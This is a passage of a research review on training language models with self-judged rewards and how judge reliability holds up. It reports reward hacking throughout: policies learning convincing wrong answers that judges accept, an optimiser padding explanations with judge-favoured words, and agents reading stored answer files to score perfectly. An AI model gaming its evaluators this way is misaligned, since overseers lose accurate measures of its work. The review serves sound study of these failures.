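SERL needed its safeguards. Without order swapping, the judge began to favor whichever answer came second, and the final win rate fell to 54.0%. Without length control, the average summary grew past 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) within a few rounds, compared with about 600 under the full method.

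During training, the judge's average reward rose from 0.45 to 0.6 and then levelled off. If no answers tie, a reward of 0.6 means that 80% of the judge's verdicts agree with the overall ranking, up from about 73%. That ranking is built from the same judge's verdicts, so the figure measures how consistent the judge is with itself. Ou and colleagues described it as 80% accuracy "in terms of global consistency" and inferred that the judgments were reliable, but a judge can be consistent and still be wrong.

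Other researchers have used similar rewards. *ConsistRM* (2026) rewards a judge for agreeing with its own current and earlier verdicts and for writing critiques that are similar in meaning. *FairJudge* (2026) rewards verdicts that stay the same across different evaluation setups.

### Why a consistent judge can be wrong

Removing a judge's random reversals can improve its accuracy, because a judge that reverses its verdict when asked again must have been wrong once. An invented example shows the limit on this improvement. A judge compares ten pairs of answers many times. It picks the better answer 80% of the time on seven pairs, but only 30% of the time on the other three. Its accuracy is 65%, and 77% of its verdicts match its own majority verdict on that pair. If training makes it give the majority verdict every time, its consistency rises to 100%, but its accuracy rises only to 70%, because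 it is now always wrong on those three pairs.

Those three pairs may matter more for the policy than the average does. Before training, the judge's verdicts on them conflicted, which weakened the push towards the worse answer. After training, the verdicts all push towards it. A judge can also get a perfect consistency score by always picking the more confident answer, because that rule ranks any four answers without contradiction.

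In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) measured how consistently ordinary judges score answers and how closely their scores match human ratings. Llama-3-8B, the model Wu and colleagues started from, scored each of 300 answers three times and gave the same score every time for 97.3% of them, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average of nine human ratings. Qwen2.5-7B was consistent on fewer answers (92.3%) but matched people slightly better, with a correlation of 0.340. The answers came from GPT-2, a very small and old model, so the correlations may not carry over to answers from a modern model. But the human raters agreed with one another almost perfectly, so disagreement among them cannot explain the low correlations.

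More capable models make consistent mistakes too. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial questions in several versions, for example reworded, translated or with the options reordered. About 60% of the wrong answers were highly consistent across versions, and in 78% of those cases the model gave the identical wrong answer every time. Keeping only consistent answers still cut the error rate by about a third. The models were answering questions, not judging answers, but a judge that relies on a mistaken belief could repeat a wrong verdict just as consistently.

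In mathematics experiments, rewarding a model for agreeing with itself can make its accuracy collapse after long training. The model answers each question many times, and its most common answer serves as the answer key. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward, like the one that Fu and colleagues analysed, drives the model towards its most likely answer, right or wrong. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), accuracy improved at first and then fell quickly, and the majority answers had been growing less accurate before the fall. When the researchers excluded the wrong majority answers from training, performance stayed stable, which suggests that these errors caused the collapse. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that using 16 or more answers per question made the collapse come sooner.

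*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers an explanation. Only the votes on a given problem reinforce what the model learns about that problem, but the votes on all the problems reinforce a habit that affects every answer, such as favouring a certain format or value. In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer to everything. A judge can choose the second answer or the longer one in every comparison, so even a slight preference for either could build up quickly. This may be why both preferences appeared in SERL when Ou and colleagues removed the safeguards.

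### Labels that do not come from the judge

Judging can be trained on labels that the judge did not produce, such as answer keys where they exist. For open-ended questions, *EvoLM* (2026) keeps the judge's weights fixed and trains a second model to write scoring criteria for each question. Training rewards that model when its criteria lead the judge to rank pairs of the policy's answers correctly.

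J-Zero labeled answers by how they were produced, and Chu and colleagues checked those labels against the verdicts of Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained to answer beat the model trained to write tasks in 88% of comparisons at first and in about 66% later, as the tasks became harder. Answers assembled from solved subtasks beat single-attempt answers only 21% of the time in round 1, so most of those labels were wrong. Their win rate passed 50% in round 4 and later reached 70% to 80%.

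The judge thus learned from many false labels early on, yet the run kept improving. But Chu and colleagues started the judge from Skywork-Reward-V2, a model already trained to score answers, so it did not have to learn judging from scratch. They left open whether a judge that writes out its verdicts and starts from the same model as the policy could learn the same way.

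## The view that self-judging rewards convincing mistakes

Training a judge may make its mistakes rarer, but training the policy can still push it toward the mistakes that remain. In July 2026, Zhou argued that a reference-free judge mainly scores how plausible an answer looks. Plausible answers are often right, so such a judge does reasonably well on ordinary answers. But a wrong answer that looks right gets the same score as a right one. If the policy can learn to write convincing answers more easily than correct ones, its score will rise while its accuracy stays the same.

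Judges tend to accept wrong answers more often than they reject right ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), wrongly accepted answers made up roughly 60–65% of the errors of the three best small judges. That figure comes from a fixed test, but Zhou wanted to know whether training multiplies such errors.

### An audit with a hidden answer key

In Zhou's training rounds on GSM8K, the policy had to return only a final answer and a trace of its working, without its usual step-by-step reasoning. The judge received both, with instructions to grade strictly and solve the problem independently, but it could write at most 256 tokens. A script then checked the policy's answers to 1,319 separate test questions against the answer key. The key never appeared in a prompt or affected training.

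The table shows the results for a policy with 4 billion weights. The last three judges graded the same answers but took no part in the training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted by the 4B judge | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that were right | about 20% | about 20% |
| Wrong answers accepted by the 4B judge | 65% | 91% |
| Wrong answers accepted by Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
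| Wrong answers accepted by Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Wrong answers accepted by Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |

The 4B judge's discrimination ended at 0.06, so it was accepting nearly every answer, right or wrong. The score did not inflate when the reward came from the answer key instead, so the training algorithm alone cannot explain the rise.

Accuracy didn't improve in that control run either. Without its reasoning, the model apparently could not solve many more problems under any reward, and persuading the judge was the main way left to raise the score. The experiment is therefore a good test of what happens when real improvement is out of reach, but weaker evidence about a policy that can still improve easily.

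Self-judging did not inflate the pass rate in every run. Zhou, the paper's only author, repeated the experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three runs, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points with no gain in accuracy, and the false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. The other two runs showed no inflation. Zhou trained no model above 14 billion weights, so the training results are not direct evidence about much larger models.

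### Why other judges accept the same mistakes

All four judges in the table became easier to fool, which suggests that the policy was not just exploiting a quirk of one judge. Capability helped a little. The 14B judge's false-positive rate started lower than the 4B judge's and rose by 20 points instead of 26, but the 14B judge still accepted three-quarters of the wrong answers.

Zhou also tried a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges that accepted an answer only if all three did. The panel passed 55% of the wrong answers, compared with the 47% expected if the judges' errors were independent. Using the panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a 14B judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%.

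Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to the same surface plausibility. Suppose judge i accepts an answer of plausibility s with probability qᵢ(s), and the judges decide independently for a given s. The chance that all three accept is q₁(s) × q₂(s) × q₃(s). If training can push s high enough for each judge to accept 95% of the time, all three will accept 86% of the time. Adding judges slows the policy down, but it can still get answers accepted by making them more plausible. The argument fails if at least one judge responds to something other than plausibility, such as the result of running a program.

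Models also make similar mistakes when they haven't been trained to score well with a judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected from random choices. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different developers.

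*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found a related pattern among 21 models. Those better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers written by themselves or closely related models, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other model families. The researchers suspected that strong models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and in 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. A model that misses an error while checking its own answer may well miss it again when judging that answer.

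Some evidence comes from models far larger than Zhou's. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro judged programs of their own that had passed an incomplete set of tests. Given one correct program and one wrong one, they scored the correct one higher about 62% and 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On programs from a model with 1.5 billion weights, the figures were 89% and 79%. The larger models' programs may contain subtler bugs, so the lower accuracy may not reflect leniency towards their own work. The cause hardly matters for self-judged training, because the judge has to grade its own programs either way.

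### What carries over to new questions

Zhou measured false positives on questions outside the training set, so the policy must have learned something more general than a list of accepted wrong answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, help narrow down what it learned. In 814 training runs, they taught models with 7 and 8 billion weights to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". On the training questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. The students had memorised particular errors rather than become generally better at fooling the judge.

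The form of an answer did carry over. When the grader favoured long answers, students wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. This suggests Zhou's policy learned a convincing way of writing out its working. A factual answer of two or three words leaves little room for that. Yue and Vance's penalty for moving away from the original model may also have limited how far the students drifted.

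Their runs showed a different danger of judges that are too strict. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 right answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave in training about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. After training, the model answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former capitals it had previously got right. When the words "I don't know" were blocked, it still gave the right answer 94% of the time. Raising the pass mark to keep out convincing mistakes can therefore train a model to stop giving whole categories of correct answers. A majority vote of five judges had much the same effect.

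### How far the score can rise above accuracy

The difference between the judge's pass rate and the policy's true accuracy, here called the score gap, has a simple upper limit. Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate and n its false-negative rate, the share of right answers it rejects. The judge accepts a(1 − n) of all answers correctly and (1 − a)f wrongly. Subtracting a from the total leaves

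score gap = (1 − a)f − an.

Since f cannot exceed 1 and n cannot fall below 0, the score gap is at most 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. In Zhou's main experiment, a was about 20% and f reached 91%, so the first term is 0.80 × 0.91, or 73 points. Training had widened the measured gap to 74 points, which matches the first term up to rounding and is nearly at the limit of 80.

The gap might shrink in a more capable model because the model makes fewer mistakes or because it catches more of them, and the formula also separates these two reasons. Rearranging it shows that f is at least the score gap divided by 1 − a. The last column below gives this lower bound for Zhou's results on four sizes of Qwen3, each acting as its own judge. The figures come from a somewhat easier subset of 128 test questions.

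| Model | Accuracy after training | Pass rate after training | Score gap | Lowest possible false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 16% | 79% | 64 points | 76% |
| 4B | 30% | 91% | 61 points | 87% |
| 8B | 33% | 95% | 62 points | 93% |
| 14B | 39% | 92% | 53 points | 87% |

The largest model had the smallest gap, but only because it got more answers right. When judging its own answers, it accepted at least 87% of the wrong ones, a larger share than the smallest model did.

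Higher accuracy can still make the problem look small. When Zhou let the models reason in writing, accuracy rose to between 76% and 88%, and the score gap shrank to about 9 to 13 points. At that accuracy the gap could be at most 12 to 24 points, so the judge may have accepted many of the remaining errors.

Harder problems bring back the room for error. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning turned on, write 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems, then kept the program that the same model rated highest. Hidden tests showed how many worked. The score gap was 20 points with one program per problem and 59 points with 16 to choose from, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. No training took place, so selecting for a high score was enough to widen the gap. In training, a policy learns nothing from problems it always solves, so developers will tend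 to pick harder ones as models improve, which will keep 1 − a well above zero.

### Committing to an answer first

Telling the judge to work out the problem and reject any answer it was unsure of did not work. With the policy's answer in view, the 4B judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers written after training. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and counted the policy's answer as accepted only if they matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was still in the prompt. Hiding the policy's answer gave almost the same result, and the judge still accepted 97% of right answers.

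A judge that accepts only answers matching its own can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed the rate at which it fails on the questions the policy got wrong. Zhou's judge failed on about 7% of questions when it solved them alone, and its false-positive rate was lower still because two wrong answers don't often coincide. A judge that had solved the problems independently could not have accepted 72% of wrong answers, as happened before, so seeing the policy's answers must have influenced its verdicts.

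When this method supplied the training reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. Accuracy stayed flat, as it had with the answer key, so the method prevented inflation without improving the policy. Part of its advantage may come from extra reasoning, since in the Gemma runs the judge that solved the problem could write 2,048 tokens, while the judge that scored answers could write 256.

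A judge that commits to its own solution first should improve as the model does, because a better solver fails less often. This gives the hopeful view of self-judging some support, but only on problems the judge can solve. On the programming problems, committing first cut the 8B judge's score gap from 38 to 23 points. It raised the 1.7B judge's gap from 59 to 64 points, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. Moving from 8B to 14B brought no further gain.

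Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested the remedy with a much stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote short Python programs in 12 batches of eight, and the two best-scoring programs from each batch seeded the next. Half of the score came from visible tests and half from the judge. One task was to merge number ranges that touch. The search settled on a program that also merged ranges that don't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4, and the judge quoted the faulty line as a reason for full marks. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored highly but failed hidden tests. When the judge committed to its own solution first, that number fell to zero in both runs.

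On a second task, reading durations written as text, having the judge commit to its own solution first raised the number of faulty programs with high scores from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's solution accepted badly formed input, and in one run the programs ended up exactly as correct as that solution.

Gozel then asked each judge to solve the tasks three times. Opus 4.8 solved the range task once, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, solved it all three times. Haiku had also been much harder to fool on that task, with only 4 faulty programs out of 96 scoring highly even when it didn't commit to a solution first. Gozel concluded that reliability depends on the judge and the task together, not on the size of the model. Luck also seems to have played a part, since a judge that solves a task one time in three could easily have committed to a wrong solution. The study covers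 four small tasks, only two of which left any room for false high scores, and Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. Still, others can easily copy the check by having a judge solve some problems with known answers before trusting it on similar ones.

Earlier work found similar results. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how well judges agreed with human graders on maths, reasoning and finance questions. GPT-4o's agreement score was 0.46 on questions it could answer and 0.21 on those it could not. Giving it its own answer as a reference raised the score on the questions it could not answer only to 0.24, while a reference written by a person raised it to 0.67.

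A judge that commits to its own answer first will also reject every correct answer to a question it gets wrong, and the false-positive rate doesn't count these errors. *Variation in Verification* found that judges often work out their own answer without being asked, and that on hard maths problems 39% of their wrongful rejections contained a mistake in that working. When Kim and colleagues used a judge's own answers to grade models, the judge overrated models weaker than itself and underrated stronger ones. If such a judge supplied the training reward, a policy would gain little reward for becoming more capable than the judge.

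### When the judge solves problems no better than the policy

Zhou's remedy had a large advantage that ordinary self-judged training lacks. The same model got about 20% of questions right as the policy, with its reasoning off, and 93% as the judge, with its reasoning on. If both roles can reason, the judge's answer is another attempt by an equally good solver, and training comes close to rewarding the policy for matching its own answers.

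Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on nearly the same reward, using the majority vote among 32 of its own answers as the answer key. On two sets of training problems, the model's best accuracy matched that of training on the correct answers. On a harder set of about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, and the model ended up giving almost the same final answer to every question.

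Encouraging the model to try more varied answers does not solve this. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that a bonus that treats all answers alike does not change their order of probability. Such a bonus can keep the right answer among the samples, but it cannot make it overtake a more probable wrong one.

Agreement can be enough when the aim is more modest, such as teaching a model when to trust what it already knows. Yue and Vance rewarded their students for giving the untrained model's majority answer, and for abstaining where its samples disagreed. On new questions, these students scored on average within 0.2 points out of 100 of students trained with the answer key. The votes could not drift because they came from a fixed model. For longer runs in which the judge changes with the policy, Rentschler and Roberts prevented collapse by including true answers for as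 few as 1% of questions.

Committing first also requires a final answer that a script can match. Two good essays or two sound pieces of medical advice may share hardly a sentence, so a mismatch with the judge's own version does not show that a response is wrong. Zhou suggested that a judge could commit to a list of criteria or to runnable tests instead, but did not try either.

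## The view that a judge keeps up only with outside checks

Zhou's remedy needs a judge that can solve the problem and a final answer that a script can match. A less demanding, middle position is that the model can keep judging its own work if an outside check keeps correcting it, even if the check covers only a small share of that work. On this view, greater capability alone would not keep the judge reliable, because without outside checks the model gets no new information about which answers are right.

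### True answers for one question in a hundred

Rentschler and Roberts show most clearly that a small correction can be enough. In their self-judged runs on GSM8K, accuracy at first rose almost as fast as it did with an answer key, then collapsed when training went on much longer.

The first attempt to prevent the collapse was to add judges, making the reward the average log-probability of "Yes" from the policy and three frozen models (Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo). The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed because the policy learned stock phrases that most of the judges accepted.

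Next, they put the true answer into the judge's prompt for a fraction of the training questions. With true answers for 10% of questions, accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training run. With 1%, it fell slightly but did not collapse.

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness. But the training rewards answers rather than verdicts, so any effect on the judge is indirect. A more important effect may be that empty assurances stop earning reward on questions with known answers, which would make the model less likely to offer them on other questions too.

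These rare corrections also have a strong effect because the reward is the log of the judge's probability. Suppose that, late in training, the judge gives every convincing answer a 95% to 99% probability of being correct. The rewards then differ by at most about 0.04. If seeing the true answer cuts the probability for a wrong answer to 0.1%, while a right answer in the same group stays at 99%, the two rewards differ by 6.9, about 170 times as much. This version of the algorithm does not divide the rewards by their spread, so one anchored question could outweigh a hundred ordinary ones.

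The experiment tested one small model on one easy task, and the anchored questions came from the same set as the rest. It shows that a few labels can replace many on a task where labels exist.

### How large training runs correct the judge

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a more ambitious method, in which checks on some tasks correct the judge that grades others. Kimi K2, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a model with about a trillion weights. In training, it receives rewards for mathematics and programming when its work matches an answer key or passes a test suite. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the model judges its own answers by comparing them in pairs.

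The model first learns to judge from preference datasets. It then ranks its answers against written criteria, including some meant to prevent reward hacking and some that human annotators wrote for particular kinds of instruction. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot keeps updating the judge on the policy's latest answers to checkable tasks, where the right verdict is known. The judge is therefore trained on the current policy's mistakes, at least on those tasks. Moonshot says this also improves how well the judge assesses subjective answers, but the description of the method gives no accuracy figures for the judge.

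Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, give more evidence from mathematical proofs, which are harder to check because they have no final answer to match and can reach a correct conclusion through faulty reasoning. They had mathematicians score model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). They trained a judge, which they call a verifier, to list a proof's flaws and predict the mathematician's score. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between the two scores.

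This reward left a loophole, since the verifier could predict the right score and invent the flaws. The mathematicians also graded its criticisms, and a second judge, the meta-verifier, was trained on those grades. The verifier's reward was then multiplied by the meta-verifier's score. The meta-verifier's average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted scores as accurately as before. But the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from the meta-verifier, so the gain may be partly reward hacking.

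The model that wrote the proofs was a poor judge of its own work at first. Asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues made accurate self-assessment part of its reward:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score.

A worthless proof earns 0 if the model calls it perfect and up to 0.24 if the model accurately describes what is wrong with it. Only a correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

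As the proofs improved, their flaws became subtler and the mathematicians' work slower. Shao and colleagues responded by spending more computation on checking:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a flaw, the meta-verifier assesses that criticism several times, and a majority must confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score as its label. If no analysis finds a genuine flaw, the label is 1.
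4. The remaining proofs go to a mathematician or out of the dataset.

The labels then train the next verifier. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels matched expert judgment well.

Repeated readings help when each one has some chance of finding the flaw. If that chance is 10% and the readings are independent, at least one of 64 readings will find the flaw 99.9% of the time. If the verifier can't recognise the flaw at all, all 64 will miss it, and the proof will enter the training data labelled as correct.

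The final model wrote and checked its own proofs, and mathematicians graded the results on 24 problems from three competitions. It fully solved 20, including five of the six from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. All 20 proofs had passed all 64 of the model's own checks, and on the other four problems it usually identified the real errors. This is direct evidence that a judge can tell the current policy's correct proofs from its flawed ones, though it includes only four failures. The model had also learned from expert labels before training switched to automatic ones.

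Some developers have combined the two kinds of signal in other ways. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains models to predict how software environments respond to an agent's actions, using both scores against written criteria and rule-based checks. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a judge of coding agents with a reward of +1 when its verdict matches the unit tests and −1 when it does not.

Outside checks contain mistakes too. *K2-Horizon* (2026) examined tasks that an agent had failed in all four attempts. Some were hard, but in others the checking program was wrong. The most common cause was a mistake that the program shared with the reference solution, so the program accepted the reference solution and rejected every correct answer. The developers now trust such a result only after substituting the expected answer back into the original problem.

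### Critics that fall behind

A judge can also become less useful because its criteria describe mistakes the policy no longer makes. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, studied this in AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. They kept the model's weights fixed and improved its harness, the software that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. As the harness improves, subtler failures replace the common ones.

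Their method therefore renews the criteria in every round. The model proposes new criteria from failed attempts, then judges all attempts against them without knowing which succeeded. A formula compares these verdicts with the real outcomes and prioritizes the criteria that best separate current successes from failures. A new harness replaces the old one only if it scores more than 5 percentage points higher on separate validation tasks.

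With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the model, the agent completed 53.7% of unseen tasks, against 49.2% for the best rival method. With GLM-4.7-Flash, the figures were 38.0% and 32.7%. The lead was smaller on the tasks used for improvement, at 1.7 and 2.7 points, which suggests that the method also reduces overfitting. But the method uses real outcomes both to rank the criteria and to decide which changes to accept, and the rival methods differ from it in many ways, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of up-to-date criteria.

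Similar results come from other kinds of agent. *VeriFine* (2026) trains models to reason about physical scenes, and in each round it recalibrates the judge on errors that the improved policy has exposed. The policy's score from a fixed outside evaluator rose from 60.56 to 71.61 in three rounds, and the judge's final correlation with human ratings was 0.82. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) updates its critic along with the agent and gives the critic the official score before it writes comments.

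Correcting a judge can also reduce some of its errors while increasing others. In *JET* (2026), a program rewrites the judge's code so that the judge predicts real task rewards more closely. On partly completed tasks, the revised judge's error was 23% to 25% lower than that of a judge with fixed criteria, but on complete failures the judge with fixed criteria was more accurate. A policy trained on the revised judge might therefore get better guidance on partly completed tasks and worse guidance on complete failures.

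### Labels that decide when to stop

The outside check does not have to be part of the reward. Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *RecurSE*, trained a judge on its own assessments and used human-verified labels only to choose which version of the judge to keep.

Their judge decides whether an answer meets each of several written criteria and explains why. A checker, which is an up-to-date copy of the same model, then grades the explanation from 0 to 4, and this grade is the judge's only reward. The arrangement resembles the earlier meta-judge, and its first version had a similar weakness. In that version, the checker answered "yes" or "no" in the same format as the judge, and training made the shared model say "yes" more often. The average reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698, but accuracy stayed at 73%. With the 0-to-4 grade, the reward rose from 0.484 to 0.656 and accuracy rose from 72.4%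 to 78.7%.

Even then, the improvement did not last. The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's results on the hard criteria that Liu and colleagues monitored during training and on five other tests.

| | Before training | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard criteria, monitored | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| Full set of criteria, similar questions | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| HealthBench (medical answers) | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
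| RubricBench (pairs of answers) | 76.0% | 79.1% | 77.8% |
| ProfBench (professional tasks) | 73.1% | 74.7% | 71.5% |
| Summaries, correlation with human ratings | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

Accuracy on the monitored criteria was still rising at step 200, but the result on every other test was lower than at step 130. Anyone who chose a version by that accuracy alone would have kept the wrong one.

Liu and colleagues chose step 130 with an index that also tracks the checker:

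V = (A + 2(1 − e)) / 3.

In the index, A is the judge's accuracy and e is the checker's average error, both measured on 100 human-verified prompts. The checker's error counts twice because training depends on the difference between two grades, and each grade can be wrong. The index peaked at 0.742 (95% interval 0.685 to 0.797). The interval is wide, but the five other tests support the same choice.

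The larger Qwen3.6-27B kept its accuracy better. Between its best version and the end of training, its accuracy rose from 80.6% to 81.9% on RubricBench and fell from 86.6% to 86.5% on HealthBench. Gemma-4-E4B, a smaller model, also declined only slightly. Size may have helped the 27B model, but it was the only one trained with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

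The comparison between checkers was also mixed. Accuracy on the hard criteria reached only 62.7% when the checker was a frozen copy of the starting model, which supports the idea that judge and checker should improve together. A separate 27B checker did about as well as the changing checker on the hard criteria, much worse on HealthBench, and slightly better on RubricBench and the summaries.

The better judge chose somewhat better training pairs. A Qwen3.6-27B policy trained on its labels scored 1.6 to 2.4 points higher on three benchmarks than one trained on the untrained judge's labels. Stopping early preserves such gains but also ends the improvement, so it cannot help a judge keep up with a policy that continues to learn.

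### A judge that advises but does not decide

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues for giving the judge less authority. Wahi spent months running systems, mostly for reviewing contracts, in which one model (the optimiser) rewrites the instructions of another (the agent) to raise its score. Wahi found that the optimiser exploited errors in the scoring. In one case, it filled explanations with words that the judge scored highly. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

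Improving the judge proved difficult. Wahi tuned one to rate code from 1 to 5, and it matched the reference score exactly on 80% of the 15 items used for tuning. On the full set of 54 items, it matched on 51.9%, which implies about 41% on the other 39. The drop looks like overfitting, but some of it may reflect errors in the reference scores, because senior engineers scored only the 15 tuning items and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the rest.

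Four rounds of rewriting the judge's criteria did not raise agreement on the full set. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, a gain of five items. Wahi concluded that restricting what a judge can do works better than telling it what to value.

In the resulting system, a proposed change must first pass mechanical checks, such as whether the output format still works. A model then reviews the change. It can reject a change that passed these checks but cannot approve one that failed. Finally, the system keeps the change only if the measured pass rate does not fall. In about fifty rounds, the mechanical safeguards blocked or reversed 13 changes, six of them because the pass rate had dropped.

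Some test sets also include a case that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score indicates cheating. Such a case revealed that agents scoring 100% on 47 contract cases had read stored answers. Without access to the answer files, one of these agents scored 68.1%.

These safeguards depend on accurate labels. A data-processing error once marked a contract with missing tax clauses as compliant, and the optimiser then deleted the correct tax rules from the agent's instructions. For free-form work, a language-model judge decides whether each case passes, so the pass rate used to accept or reject a change still depends partly on the judge's own verdicts.

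### Whether the correction carries over to tasks without checks

The main objection to this middle position, which Wahi's free-form cases illustrate, is that outside checks are easiest to find for mathematics and code, where developers need a judge least. Those checks are much more useful if correcting a judge on mathematics and code also improves its verdicts on essays or advice, as Moonshot expects.

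Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *URPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mixtures of preference data (answers already ranked by quality), mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, and open-ended questions on which the model graded its own answers. They then tested its judging on RewardBench, a fixed set of answer comparisons.

| Training data | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
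|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.6 | 46.6 | 65.8 | 50.8 | 57.2 |
| Checkable and open-ended | 76.4 | 48.9 | 61.4 | 62.9 | 62.4 |
| Preference only (separate judge) | 96.7 | 63.8 | 86.9 | 86.8 | 83.6 |
| Preference and open-ended | 93.2 | 71.7 | 88.7 | 85.3 | 84.7 |
| Preference and checkable | 94.7 | 73.7 | 87.4 | 84.9 | 85.2 |

Adding checkable problems to preference data raised the judge's average score by 1.6 points, and Lu and colleagues concluded that reasoning skills transfer to judging. Nearly all of the gain came from hard chat comparisons, which fits that conclusion. But the reasoning score fell by 2 points, and adding open-ended questions instead of checkable ones raised the average by two-thirds as much. Without preference data, the judge remained poor. Checkable tasks seem to help a little when a judge has already learned preferences from examples, but they cannot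 replace those examples.

Judges transfer much better to new answers within a checkable field. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) trained a judge on the results of running machine-learning programs, then had it predict which of two programs would perform better. Training raised its accuracy from 54.5% to 79.4%, and its accuracy was 71.5% when both programs were new to it. The judge had therefore learned more than how particular programs performed, but the new programs still did the same kind of work as those in its training.

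A self-judged reward can also teach a model something that the answer key leaves out. Rentschler and Roberts trained a model on reading-comprehension questions with known answers, and in a second run added to the reward the model's own verdict on whether the passage supported each answer. On FaithEval, a separate test whose passages contradict common knowledge, the second model followed the passage 70.4% of the time, compared with 61.8% for the first. Average accuracy on the training tasks fell from 62.1% to 57.0%, largely because of one dataset that requires calculation. These results measure the model's answers and do not show that it became a better judge.

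*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge trained for tasks without checkable answers. The judge scored 90.8 on the fixed test RM-Bench, ahead of a much larger judge's 87.3, but it could not see the policy's hidden reasoning. When training also rewarded short reasoning, the average length of the policy's reasoning fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the scores the judge gave it improved. Mixing checkable tasks back into the training did not fix this, even when they made up 30% of the prompts. Checking answers on one set of tasks doesn't necessarily restrain what a policy does on another.

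Developers can instead build a check for the open-ended task itself. *Reward Engine* (2026) tests a scoring method on counterexamples, repairs it, confirms that it still handles all the earlier cases, and freezes it before use. In medicine, the developers of Baichuan M2 had a model write the scoring criteria, but *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* points out that medical records and conversations still shaped what those criteria rewarded. Both approaches need someone to supply examples or standards for the task, which is the work that self-judging was meant to avoid.

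## Whether checking gets easier relative to answering as models grow

Without outside checks, a model has only its own verdicts to learn from, and these help only if it checks answers better than it produces them. People often have this advantage. Someone who cannot factor a large number can still multiply two proposed factors and see whether the product matches. If models have the same advantage and it grows with size, self-judged training should become more useful as models improve, but they will learn less and less from their own verdicts if answering catches up with checking.

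### Two measures of the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the generation-verification gap to measure this advantage. A model answers each question many times, and a judge filters the answers. The gap is the accuracy of the answers that survive minus the accuracy of all of them. In symbols, for an answering model f and a judge g,

gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f),

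where J is average accuracy. In self-judging, f and g are the same model.

A very accurate model has little room to improve, so its gap must be small no matter how well it judges. Song and colleagues therefore also defined a relative gap, which is the gain on each question divided by the largest gain possible on that question, averaged over questions.

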